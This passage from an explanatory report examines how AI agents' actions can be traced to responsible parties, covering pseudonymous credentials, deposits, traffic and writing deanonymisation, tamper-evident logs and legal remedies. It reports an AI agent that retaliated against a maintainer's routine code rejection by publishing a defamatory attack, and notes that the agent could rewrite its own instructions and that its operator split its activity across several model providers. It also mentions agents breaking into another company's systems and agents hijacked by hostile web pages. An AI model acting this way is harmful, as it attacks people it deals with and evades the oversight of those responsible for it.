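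No judge is needed there, because the arithmetic proves the cheating. Whether an order is fraudulent or a request is banned is a matter of judgement, so Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit for breaches of the provider's rules. The provider can destroy this deposit but can't keep it, so it gains nothing from a false accusation, though the victim of a real breach receives nothing either. Each destruction appears on a public record, so outsiders can see how often a provider does this.

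Someone independent would have to decide whether the shop deserves compensation. Suppose an arbitrator controls a $2,000 deposit that backs the studio's credential. The shop submits its signed orders and proof of its loss, and the agent can respond under its pseudonym. If the shop wins, the arbitrator pays the shop's loss up to $2,000, and nobody learns the studio's name. The arbitrator could be wrong or corrupt, but the studio would lose at most $2,000, whereas a corrupt opener could permanently expose the studio's identity.

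One reader of the *ZK API Usage Credits* proposal objected that a blockchain deposit is itself a public transaction, which may lead back to a named account at a currency exchange. Another noticed that a user could deliberately expose their own key and recover the deposit before the provider had collected its fees, and suggested freezing the deposit long enough for others to make claims.

### When the harm is larger than the deposit

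If each of the thirty-one fraudulent orders cost the shop $400, it lost $12,400. A $2,000 deposit would leave the shop $10,400 short, and a dishonest studio could treat the deposit as a cost of doing business. A ban would prevent the next fraud but would not repay the shop for this one.

Supporters can answer that the shop should never let an unnamed customer owe it more than the deposit. If the agent can have only five unsettled orders at a time, the fraud stops at $2,000, and the deposit covers it. This would work for purchases, but it would be expensive for honest customers. If a fraud can take six weeks to discover, a studio that orders five times a week has thirty unsettled orders and needs a deposit of $12,000. Large companies could afford that more easily than a two-person studio could.

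Some harms have no such limit. An agent might publish thousands of medical records or break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, and no ordinary deposit would cover the damage. Chaum accepted that an automated system can only lock out a serious offender, but he argued that the same was true of systems that identify people, because offenders can always go "underground". His point is fair for software but less convincing for courts, which can seize a named person's assets or send them to prison.

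A better reply, taken from the debate on open identity, is to require a traceable credential only for dangerous actions and rely on deposits for the rest. This means accepting that the approach can't serve every agent, and somebody would have to decide in advance which actions are dangerous.

### What the shop can and cannot do

Suppose the registry issues one blind credential per principal, the shop uses Tsang and colleagues' ban list, and an arbitrator controls a $2,000 deposit. The table shows how the shop would fare after the thirty-one orders.

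| What the shop wants | Can it do this? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a verified principal stands behind the agent | Yes | The credential proves it without a name |
| Limit unsettled orders | Yes | The credential allows a fixed number until earlier orders are cleared |
| Ban the agent after discovering the fraud | Yes | The shop lists the ticket stored with a bad order |
| Tell that one customer placed all thirty-one orders | Not from the credential | The tickets look unrelated, although a shared delivery address could give it away |
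| Recover its money | Up to $2,000 | The arbitrator can pay out only the deposit |
| Warn the developers that someone has hijacked their agent | No | It can only send a message to the agent itself |
| Find out whom to sue | Not from the credential | The registry knows who its members are but not which one placed an order |

Even under a court order, the registry would have nothing useful to hand over. A thief who copied both the registry's files and the shop's log couldn't use the credential to link them. The shop would still have ordinary evidence, since somebody had to receive the plywood and the payment may lead to a bank account. If the agent had bought software or computing time with an untraceable payment, the shop might have no such evidence.

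The studio could still choose to identify itself. In Chaum's payment system, only the payer could allow someone to trace a payment, and people could prove they had not taken part in a particular transaction. The two developers might come forward to get the ban lifted and recover part of their deposit if a hostile web page had hijacked the agent, but they would have good reason to stay silent if they had planned the fraud themselves.

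## Whether separated records can be rejoined without permission

Every design that separates the records relies on the registry's file and the shop's log staying apart until someone uses the join key. But both records concern the same studio, which leaves traces unrelated to the key, such as when its agent is active, how the agent behaves and what it writes. Someone who compares these traces may work out who runs agent 4417 without permission from a registry, a quorum or a court.

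To test whether separated records can be rejoined, researchers use matchers, programs that compare an unknown record with a set of candidates. A matcher's recall is the share of true matches it finds, its precision is the share of its reported matches that are correct, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. The number of candidates matters as much as these scores, because a matcher that rarely errs among ten candidates can still make many errors among 10,000.

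### Timing attacks on Tor

In 2004, Dingledine and colleagues conceded that Tor does not completely prevent end-to-end timing or intersection attacks. In an intersection attack, an observer notes who is online each time a pseudonym is active and rules out everyone else. Suppose 10,000 people use a network and each is online at random 10% of the time. About 1,000 of them will be online during a pseudonym's first visit, but only about one user other than the pseudonym's owner will be online by chance for all of the first four visits. The shop has the exact times of thirty-one orders. An agent that runs day and night would be harder to single out this way.

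Machine learning has made it easier to match the two ends of a connection. *Early-MFC* (2025) describes two earlier systems, DeepCorr and DeepCoFFEA. DeepCorr learned from examples how traffic entering Tor relates to traffic leaving it. DeepCoFFEA divides a connection into short windows, tests whether the two ends match in each one, and counts each result as a vote. Voting can greatly reduce false matches. Suppose a window votes "match" 90% of the time for a true pair and 5% of the time for an unrelated pair. If at least four of five windows must vote "match", about 92% of true pairs pass but only 0.003% of unrelated ones, provided that the windows' errors are independent.

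An attacker can also add a timing pattern to traffic at one end and look for it at the other, as Tor's designers warned. *ActiveFlowMark* (2026) assesses Tor against a recent attack of this kind, which marks a connection by varying its bandwidth.

Police appear to have used timing analysis to identify Tor users. The German television programme Panorama reported in September 2024 that investigators had done so. According to CyberInsider, the report involved agencies in Germany, the United States and Britain, and the method relied on surveillance of relays, not on a flaw in Tor's software. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had seen documents from the investigation. Security Affairs quotes Matthias Marx, of the club, as saying they strongly suggested that the authorities had "repeatedly and successfully carried out timing analysis attacks against selected Tor users".

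The Tor Project replied that it had not received the technical details. From the information it had, it described a narrower case, in which investigators identified one user of Ricochet, a chat program its developers had retired long before (isabela and pavel, 2024, *Is Tor still safe to use?*). The project believed the investigators had first discovered the user's guard, or long-term entry relay. The user's version lacked a defence against this that a successor program had included since June 2022. The project maintained that Tor was still safe for most people.

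The two accounts differ on how many people were affected, but in both, the method worked at least once. Successful cases don't show how often it fails or identifies the wrong person.

Ricochet made each user reachable as an onion service, so an outsider could contact a user repeatedly and make the user's software build a new circuit each time. With enough attempts, one of the outsider's own relays was likely to end up next to the user's guard. An agent that accepts requests from strangers through an onion service would give them the same opportunity, whereas an agent that only places orders decides when to connect.

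### What an agent's encrypted traffic reveals

Most hosted language models send their answers a few letters or words at a time. Encryption hides the text but leaves the size of each piece almost unchanged, so a network provider sees a sequence of sizes and pauses that depends on the answer.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could use these sequences to spot a conversation on a chosen topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and estimated how well these would work if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 of the models, the estimated precision was 100% when the classifier was set to find between 5% and 20% of the target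 conversations.

These estimates are fragile. When the researchers set the classifiers to find half of the target conversations, precision stayed at 100% for eight of the 17 models and fell to 10.5% or less for the other nine. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the full set, would explain the 10.5%. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce 4.3 false alarms and, on average, half a true detection. The 100% figures therefore probably reflect no false alarms in a fairly small test, and a search of millions of conversations could still produce many. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, though they expect attackers with more data to do better.

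By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced defences. Other providers declined to add them or did not respond. The researchers collected their main results before these fixes.

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they search, wait for tools and create files. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise 50 task-specific agents from their traffic. When the test included only those 50 agents, the classifier identified the right one 86.7% of the time, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of 0.866. When the test also included agents that were not in the training data, the median score for the original 50 stayed above 0.80.

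Zhang and colleagues then used the mix of agents each person relies on to guess their occupation from 12 broad categories. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, the right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. The figure was 58.9% across all occupations and 69.1% for 49 real participants. Three random guesses would succeed about 25% of the time if the categories were equally common.

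Teams of agents can also be recognised from their traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten small open models and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. A classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time on average, and identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing up to 90.7% of the time. Traffic from just one team member was enough to identify the task in 66.5% or 78% of cases, depending on how the team was organised.

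But a classifier's score fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on teams organised one way and tested on teams organised the other way. All the test traffic also came from models and tasks represented in the training data, so the study gives no false-positive rate for unfamiliar traffic.

None of these three studies connected a named subscriber to an order in a shop's log. The studio's network provider would have to make that connection itself. It knows the subscriber's name, and it might notice that a purchasing agent was active in the studio's office at 10:42, when agent 4417 ordered the plywood. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unapproved agents on company computers, lists the drawbacks of traffic analysis. The observer needs access to the right part of the network and a trained model for each agent and provider, and gets only a probabilistic answer that does not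 identify a particular user.

### Recognising a model or its developer from behaviour

A shop can record what an agent does on its pages without intercepting traffic. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out 1,050 tasks each on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded every click, scroll, keystroke and pause. They then used a classifier to identify the model from these records. Its F1 score was 0.96 for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks and 0.45 for the least recognisable. The average was 0.75 for complete visits and 0.27 after ten recorded events, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing.

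The classifier performed much worse on models it wasn't trained on. The researchers left one model at a time out of training and measured how well the classifier could tell that model's visits from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Most scores were above 0.6, but they ranged from 0.38 to 0.84.

Knowing the model reveals little about who runs the agent, since thousands of developers may use the same model. But the fingerprint also depends on the harness, the software that lets the model see and control the browser. A classifier trained with one harness did little better than chance with another, and training on both brought its score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The fingerprint also depends on the agent's instructions. When the researchers told agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure in one set of shopping tasks, the score of a classifier trained on ordinary instructions fell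 from 0.92 to 0.44.

Developers choose the harness and write the instructions, so an unusual combination could point to one developer. If the studio wrote its own harness, its agent might behave unlike any other visitor. A shop that saw the same behaviour from agent 4417 and from an account in the studio's name could connect the two. The studio would be harder to identify if it used a popular harness and standard instructions. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested only two harnesses and did not try to identify developers, so it is unknown how well an agent's behaviour would identify its developer.

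### What pseudonymous writing gives away

Agents also write messages, reviews and delivery notes, and language models have become good at identifying who is behind such text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

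These people had not tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. A harder test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

In a larger experiment, the researchers looked for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One language model summarised what each person had revealed, a search program found the most similar profiles, and further models compared the best candidates. With the threshold set for 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the matches. An older method based on fixed attributes, such as employer and programming language, found 0.1%.

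An agent's writing may reveal less about its owner's style, because the language model chooses the words. This protects the studio only partly, since Lermen and colleagues' method relies mainly on what people say. If the agent asks a supplier for walnut panels for a dental clinic and the studio's website later shows a dental clinic with walnut panels, the two can be linked almost regardless of how the request was worded.

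Records are also easier to match when they contain more text. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different communities, they identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% precision in both cases. A shop's log likewise grows with every order. Even a log that is safe to publish this year may not be safe once better models are available.

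### Profiles built on a shared identifier

Records can be rejoined without a matcher if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere. Suppose there are 50,000 registered agents. A printing shop can tell that agent 4417 is one of the 500 that work for design firms, and a timber shop can tell that it is one of the 250 that have goods delivered to a certain town. If the two facts are independent, the shops together can narrow the list to two or three agents, and a third shop's records could identify the right one.

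Using a different pseudonym at each shop prevents this direct comparison, but Kühlewind and colleagues warn that any other identifier the records share can still link them. For example, someone might reach two websites through separate relays but register at both with the same email address. A payment card or delivery address would link the studio's orders just as easily.

The studio could also change its pseudonym at each shop periodically, but it would lose its reputation there each time. Suppose a shop offers credit after twenty paid orders, and the studio orders five times a week, so it qualifies after four weeks. If it takes a new pseudonym every month, it has credit for only a few days before it has to start over, and if it changes every week, it never qualifies.

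A new pseudonym may not separate an agent's new records from its old ones. Lermen and colleagues split 5,000 Reddit users' comments into earlier and later sets, a year apart, and had their system match the two among 10,000 candidates. They compare this to linking an abandoned account to its replacement. The system found about a third of the matches at 99% precision. These users had kept the same account, and someone trying to hide might change their habits too. But if agent 4417 disappears on Friday and a new agent starts buying the same plywood for the same address on Monday, the shop could easily connect them without a language model.

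### Ten false matches for every true one

Suppose someone has the shop's log and the traffic records of 10,000 agent operators, one of whom is the studio. Their matcher always flags the true operator but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag the studio and about ten innocent operators (9,999 × 0.001), so each name on its list has only about a one in eleven chance of being the right one.

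A second observation with the same error rate, if independent of the first, reduces the expected number of false matches among 10,000 operators from about 10 to about 0.01. This is because the chance that an innocent operator matches both is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

| Operators searched | False matches after one observation | Share of matches that are right | False matches after two independent observations | Share of matches that are right |
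|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 91% | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 50% |

Independent tests are hard to achieve. If the ten innocent operators passed the first test because they use the same model and harness as the studio, they will probably pass again when the shop records another visit. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as the timing of orders and the content of messages, would help more than repeating one test.

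The calculation also assumes that the true operator is among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for cases where this is uncertain:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of unknown records that have a true match among the candidates. When a true match exists, T is how often the matcher finds it and M is how often it picks someone else. F is how often the matcher picks a candidate when no true match exists. Suppose T is 50%, and M and F are both 1%. If every record has a match, precision is 98%. If only one record in 100 has a match, precision drops to 33%.

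A matcher can avoid much of this problem by reporting only high-confidence matches. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, their method still found about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision when only one record in 10,000 had a match. Such a search would miss most people but expose the few with the most distinctive records.

This kind of matching can therefore expose a developer without proving much against them. A competitor who wants to know what the studio is buying may be satisfied with a short list, and someone set on harassment may not care about being wrong, but a court needs stronger evidence. He et al. argue that attribution with legal force must lead to a definite principal and not to a "probabilistic match". Investigators can still use a match to decide where to look for better evidence. If a registry or a quorum can open the pseudonym, doing so will confirm or rule out the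 suspect.

If nobody can open the record, investigators may have only the list of eleven developers. Searching all eleven offices to find one fraudulent developer would intrude on ten innocent businesses. The cryptographic protections against false accusation don't help those ten, because they only prevent forged signatures and proofs, and matching records involves neither. A private match also leaves no entry in any opener's log, so the people who monitor openings would never know about it.

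### What the defences cost

Padding and dummy messages disguise the size and timing of traffic, but Kühlewind and colleagues observe that few systems use them because they can add a lot of overhead. Tor's designers had pointed out that some attacks remain possible even with constant padding on every link. In *Whisper Leak*, dummy messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic. For one of the models hardest to protect, they lowered the attack's combined score for precision and recall from 98.1% to 93.3%.

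| Defence | What it hides | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding and dummy messages | The size of messages, and partly their timing | More traffic, two to three times as much for dummy messages in *Whisper Leak* | Some patterns in size and timing, and everything the shop records |
| Delay and batching | The exact timing | Slower answers and orders | Which agents take part over many batches |
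| Shared relays | The network address | Dependence on the relay's operator, and often on a few large companies | Timing and size, which the relay can observe |
| Rotating identifiers | The link between one period or shop and another | Lost reputation, and more join keys to protect | Addresses, habits and the content of orders |

Batching, in which a provider sends several pieces of an answer together, was more effective for most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or tested. Batches of five or more pieces removed most of the risk but made the display less smooth. A smooth display is less useful to an agent than to a person watching the answer appear, so providers could offer agents larger batches or send the whole answer at once.

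Small random delays between an agent's actions on a page are less promising. In tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the delays made a classifier trained on ordinary visits less accurate, but it regained most of its accuracy after training on delayed visits because it relied more on what the agents clicked. A five-second pause before each of 100 actions would also add more than eight minutes to a visit.

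Longer delays could suit agents better than people browsing the web, since the studio can often wait an hour for its agent to order plywood. A relay could collect orders from many agents, shuffle them, and release them together once an hour, much as Chaum's mixes did with email. If 1,000 agents took part each time, the timing of one order would narrow its source only to those 1,000. Over thirty-one orders, though, the studio's agent might be the only one in every batch. To prevent this, agents would have to send dummy orders whenever they had nothing to buy, which would add extra traffic, as padding does.

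None of these measures removes identifying details from the orders. Lermen and colleagues suggest that online platforms limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying of their data. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block this use of their models, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. A shop can help more by storing less data. For example, if the agent signed the order and the delivery notes separately, the shop could delete the notes after the return period and still have a signed order to take to court.

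## Whether a trace reaches the responsible party and helps those harmed

Few victims of an AI agent will have a signed order to take to court, because most services don't ask agents for signatures. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, had no signed order in February 2026, when an agent that nobody admitted to running published an attack on him.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

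In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. He closed the proposal, a routine rejection, because the project requires a person who understands the change to stand behind any new code. The agent looked up his earlier work and personal information, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It also posted a link to the post in reply to the rejection (Willison, 2026).

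The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible for it in theory, but in practice finding out whose computer it runs on "is impossible". That is true for a private person, but a court could have ordered GitHub to hand over the email address and network addresses it would normally have for the account. Shambaugh doesn't mention anyone trying this in his posts.

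Shambaugh had more success in establishing what the agent did. He used a method sent in by a reader to reconstruct 59 hours of continuous activity from GitHub's data. The agent acted at regular intervals day and night, and the attack appeared eight hours in. GitHub had made the record, so the agent's operator could not easily have rewritten it. The record linked the attack to the agent but contained no clue to the operator's name.

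The operator came forward after six days, still anonymously. They said they had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. In effect, the operator had built their own version of the separation this design depends on, but without a join key. The tracing method of Chocron and colleagues, which searches a model provider's logs, would have needed help from whichever provider's model had read the planted signal.

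The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their usual instruction about GitHub comments was "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an AI had written it. He had earlier asked anyone claiming to operate the agent to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This test can prove that someone controls an account, but not their legal identity. Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location and demographic, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

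The table shows how each of the four views might have changed the outcome if GitHub had demanded a credential from every agent.

| View | What Shambaugh could have obtained | What he would still have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Open identity | The operator's name on the day of the attack, and a chance to ask them to switch the agent off | Proof of whether the operator had ordered it |
| Link divided between institutions | The name, if an authority made valid demands of both | A quick way to reach the operator |
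| Cryptographic quorum | The name and a proof that the opening was correct, if enough openers agreed | Any certainty that openers would act over one blog post |
| Checkable but never traceable | A ban on the operator's other agents, and perhaps money from a deposit | Anyone to sue |

An open identity would have helped Shambaugh most, but it would also have exposed the operator to thousands of angry strangers before anyone knew what had happened. None of the four approaches would have stopped the operator from opening an ordinary account and letting the agent pass as a person. A rule for agents works only if GitHub can recognise them or asks people for proof as well.

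### Whether only attribution gives victims a remedy

He and colleagues compare four ways of holding agents accountable: watching what they do, giving them reputations, preventing harmful actions, and attributing actions to a legal principal. They argue that only attribution has legal force. Someone may observe everything an anonymous agent does and still have no one to sue. A bad reputation may warn future customers, but it doesn't compensate people the agent has already harmed. Prevention will sometimes fail, and the law then has to deal with the resulting harm.

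They limit the claim to acts with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract, and regard the other three methods as useful additions. They also admit that their design weakens those methods, because a service that can't tell when different agents act for the same principal can't see that the principal has offended before.

The matplotlib case supports much of this argument. Shambaugh had a detailed record of the agent's activity but nobody to hold responsible. Reputation did little to restrain an account its operator could abandon. By Shambaugh's estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Reputation works better in groups whose members already know one another. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* suggests that if agents began writing for the magazine or sitting actuaries' exams, the profession would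 probably identify and discipline their creators.

Still, a victim doesn't always need the culprit's name. If an agent floods matplotlib with poor code, the volunteers mainly want it to stop, and blocking the account stops it until the operator opens another. GitHub can also remove a defamatory page without knowing who wrote it. Blocking is less useful after a loss, because it doesn't return the shop's $12,400.

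Insurance can compensate victims without identifying who was responsible. Suppose each shop has a 1% chance per year of losing $12,400 to an unidentified agent. An insurer could cover each shop for $124 a year plus its own costs. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, similarly compensates people injured by drivers whom nobody can trace. The claim by He and colleagues is therefore too strong if it means that a victim can't receive compensation without attribution. But honest shops pay for the fraud through their premiums, and the fraudster has no reason to stop. An insurer that has paid a claim will also usually want the fraudster's name so that it can recover the money.

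The law can also hold responsible a party the victim already knows. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The customer didn't have to trace anything, because the airline offered the chatbot as part of its own service. If the law made a purchasing platform liable for every order from its account, the shop could claim from the platform, which would then have to identify the responsible customer. The platform would have a strong reason to keep good records, but it might also turn away customers as small as the studio.

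These examples narrow the claim but don't overturn it. A judgment against the wrongdoer requires attributing the act to them, while compensation requires only that someone identifiable has a duty to pay.

### What a log can and cannot prove

It is unclear who was to blame for the attack on Shambaugh, largely because logs are missing. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The version that MJ Rathbun's operator published contains the line "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when it had appeared. If the operator wrote the line, they had prepared the agent for a fight. If the agent added it, more of the blame may belong to software that lets an agent rewrite its own instructions. A reliable history of the file would help settle this, but Shambaugh points out that the operator may have invented the whole document.

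An agent's operator has the most reason to alter its log and is also best able to, because the log usually sits on a machine the operator controls. A hash chain can expose alterations, though it can't prevent them. The software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry together with the previous fingerprint, so a change to one entry affects every fingerprint that follows.

Suppose someone at the studio tells the agent to buy 90 sheets of plywood and later regrets it. The studio changes the recorded request from 90 sheets to 40 so that it can blame a web page the agent read. In this simplified example, the software calculates each fingerprint by adding the entry's number to the previous fingerprint, squaring the sum, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. The first fingerprint is the remainder of 90², which is 20. The second entry's number is 17, so its fingerprint is the remainder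 of (20 + 17)², which is 56.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the studio changes entry 1 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User asks for 90 sheets | 20 | 85 |
| 2. Agent reads web page 17 | 56 | 1 |
| 3. Agent orders 90 sheets | 5 | 100 |
| 4. Shop promises delivery on the 12th | 87 | 20 |

If the agent sent the final fingerprint, 87, to the shop at the time, comparing it with the altered log will expose the change, because the altered log ends in 20. If nobody outside the studio has a copy of that fingerprint, the studio can recalculate all four fingerprints and present a consistent false log. With such small numbers, it could also try different entries until one produced 87. That search is infeasible with a real hash function such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results.

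A Merkle tree makes it easier to check one entry without seeing the others. The software calculates fingerprints A, B, C and D for the four entries. It combines A with B and C with D, then combines those two results into a value called the root. To prove that the order in entry 3 belongs to the log, the studio shows the shop that entry, fingerprint D, and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The shop calculates C from the entry, combines it with D, and combines that result with the fingerprint of A and B to recompute the root. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long.

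The studio can therefore publish the root and keep the entries private if it takes some precautions. If an entry could contain only an order for between 1 and 1,000 sheets, anyone with its fingerprint could calculate the fingerprint of each possible order and find the match. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this, and the studio can disclose an entry's random number if a court needs to see that entry. The agent should publish roots on a fixed schedule, since publishing after every order would reveal when it was active. Independent witnesses should also sign each root, so the studio can't show one version to the shop and a different one to the court.

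Neither method proves that the log is complete or accurate. If the agent placed a fifth order with logging switched off, the four recorded entries would still pass every check. They would also pass if the agent had written something false in them. The fingerprints show only that nobody has changed the entries since the root was published.

Services can close part of this gap. A shop could refuse any order that comes without proof that the agent has logged it. It could also require the agent to number its orders, so that a jump from order 12 to order 14 would show that one was missing. Both sides' records could also be compared. If the shop has 31 signed orders and the agent's log has 30, the studio would need to explain the difference. But these checks cover only services that ask for them.

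### When the named party is not the one at fault

A complete log and a successful opening may still lead to someone who did nothing wrong, for example if an attacker stole the agent's key. The security analysis by He and colleagues excludes stolen keys, although their system includes some protection when an owner first links an agent. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reports that a configuration error at Moltbook, a social network for agents, would have let anyone post as any of them. A trace of such a post would have led to the agent's owner, even if an outsider had written it.

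The studio can ask the registry to cancel a stolen key, and independent timestamps can show which orders were placed after the cancellation. This doesn't settle who pays for orders placed before anyone noticed the theft. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A similar rule for agents would protect the studio, but the shop or its insurer would bear almost the whole loss.

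If sub-agents share the main agent's key, as they can in the Chinese system, a trace can't show which of them acted. This may not matter to a court that only wants to know who the principal is, but it does matter if the studio has to find out which sub-agent a hostile web page took over, or prove that only one of them misbehaved. Sharing a key also increases the risk of theft. If six programs hold the same key and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. The studio could avoid both problems by giving each sub-agent its own key and having the main agent sign a statement of what that sub-agent may do.

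Signatures don't protect against a principal who is only a stand-in. Someone planning a fraud can pay, threaten or impersonate a real person and register agents in that person's name. The trace then works as designed but leads to somebody who knows little and may have no money. Some researchers expect this to happen, because every system that requires real names has produced a market in verified accounts.

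The design makes stand-ins cheap because one face scan is enough for any number of agents. If a fraudster pays a stand-in $500 and registers 50 agents in that person's name, each agent costs $10. Requiring a new face scan for every agent would raise the price, but it would also burden honest developers. The law could make people liable for any agent registered in their name, which would discourage them from lending it for money but would also punish people who were threatened into it. Otherwise, investigators have to follow the payments and deliveries from the stand-in to whoever is behind the fraud.

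Some harm also happens outside any channel that records the agent's identity. He and colleagues rely on ordinary evidence in those cases. If GitHub had required a signature for MJ Rathbun's code but the company hosting its blog had not, the attack published on the blog would have been unsigned. But the agent had posted a link to the attack on GitHub, and a signature on that comment would have connected the attack to the agent. A more careful operator could have prevented this by telling the agent never to mention the blog.

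### When the trace names the operator but the developer is at fault

MJ Rathbun's operator supervised it little and left it running for six days after the attack, which is a strong argument for blaming the operator. But other parties contributed. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md contains instructions for the agent to have opinions and to update the file as it learns who it is. A provider supplied the model that wrote the attack, whereas Shambaugh believed that ChatGPT and Claude would have refused such a request on their own websites. An opening that ended with the operator's name would not show how to divide responsibility among these parties.

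The problem is worse when the same fault affects many operators. Suppose 400 small firms use a purchasing program with a bug that makes its agents repeat orders. Each shop sees a few bad orders under different pseudonyms, and each trace leads to a different firm. The unlinkability that protects the firms also makes the common cause harder to see, so they may all look careless even though the developer caused every loss.

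Logs can help if each entry includes the model, the software version and a fingerprint of the instructions in force. Shops could then report incidents by software version without identifying any principal. This works well for widely used software but poorly for the studio, which is the only user of the agent it wrote, so the agent's version number would identify the studio.

Even if an operator proves that the developer was at fault, its contract with the developer may limit what it can recover. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured individuals claim from a manufacturer without proving negligence, but a company such as the shop can't use it to recover its trading losses.

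### What a victim must do when only a court can open the link

If only a legal authority can open a pseudonym, the shop can't investigate the fraud by itself. He and his colleagues acknowledge that private identification is impossible by design, so a victim has to start a lawful trace or go without redress. They argue that any method the shop could use would also be available to companies that want to exploit the studio's identity. They accept that anyone who finds this argument insufficient should reject the model.

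In a system that private victims can use through the civil courts, the shop would have to take roughly these steps:

1. It saves the signed orders, the credential and evidence of its loss, and asks other services to preserve their logs before they delete them.
2. It files a claim against an unnamed defendant and asks the court to order an opening.
3. It shows that the signatures are valid and that the orders were probably fraudulent. The defendant may be able to object under the pseudonym.
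4. If the court agrees, the registry or the openers reveal the principal.
5. The shop serves the claim on that person or company and proves that they are legally responsible.
6. If it wins, it still has to collect the money.

American courts have experience with the second and third steps because people often sue anonymous internet users. A New Jersey appeals court set out an influential test in 2001, when the software company Dendrite sought the names of anonymous critics. The company had to try to notify the critics, identify the statements it objected to, and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously.

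Shambaugh might have had trouble passing such a test. The attack contained invented details, which could support a defamation claim, but much of it was speculation about his motives, which an American court might treat as opinion. He would also have had to show that the operator was at fault for something they said they had neither ordered nor read, and little defamation law deals with statements written by a program.

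Going to court costs too much for many smaller victims. Suppose an opening succeeds 90% of the time, the person it names is responsible and able to pay 80% of the time, and the shop then wins 70% of its cases. If these chances are independent, the shop can expect to recover about half its loss (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). That is about $6,250 of the full $12,400, which may justify spending $5,000 on the case. For a single $400 order it is about $200, less than a lawyer would charge for a first letter. A linkable pseudonym therefore helps the shop recover its losses, as well as helping its security staff, because it lets the shop combine thirty-one small losses into one claim.

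A simpler option would be for the registry to forward complaints without revealing the developer's name. The shop would send a message addressed to agent 4417, and the registry would pass it on to the studio. Two honest developers whose agent had been hijacked could then switch it off and offer a refund the same day. MJ Rathbun's operator responded anonymously to public appeals, which a forwarded message could have replaced. A dishonest operator would ignore the message, but the shop would lose little by trying this before going to court.

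### Logging and identification duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most detailed record-keeping duties, but most of the relevant ones don't apply yet. The law distinguishes a provider, roughly the developer, from a deployer, roughly the operator. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

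*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The table combines the duties in the Act's original 2024 text with the current dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Does it identify the operator? |
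|---|---|---|---|
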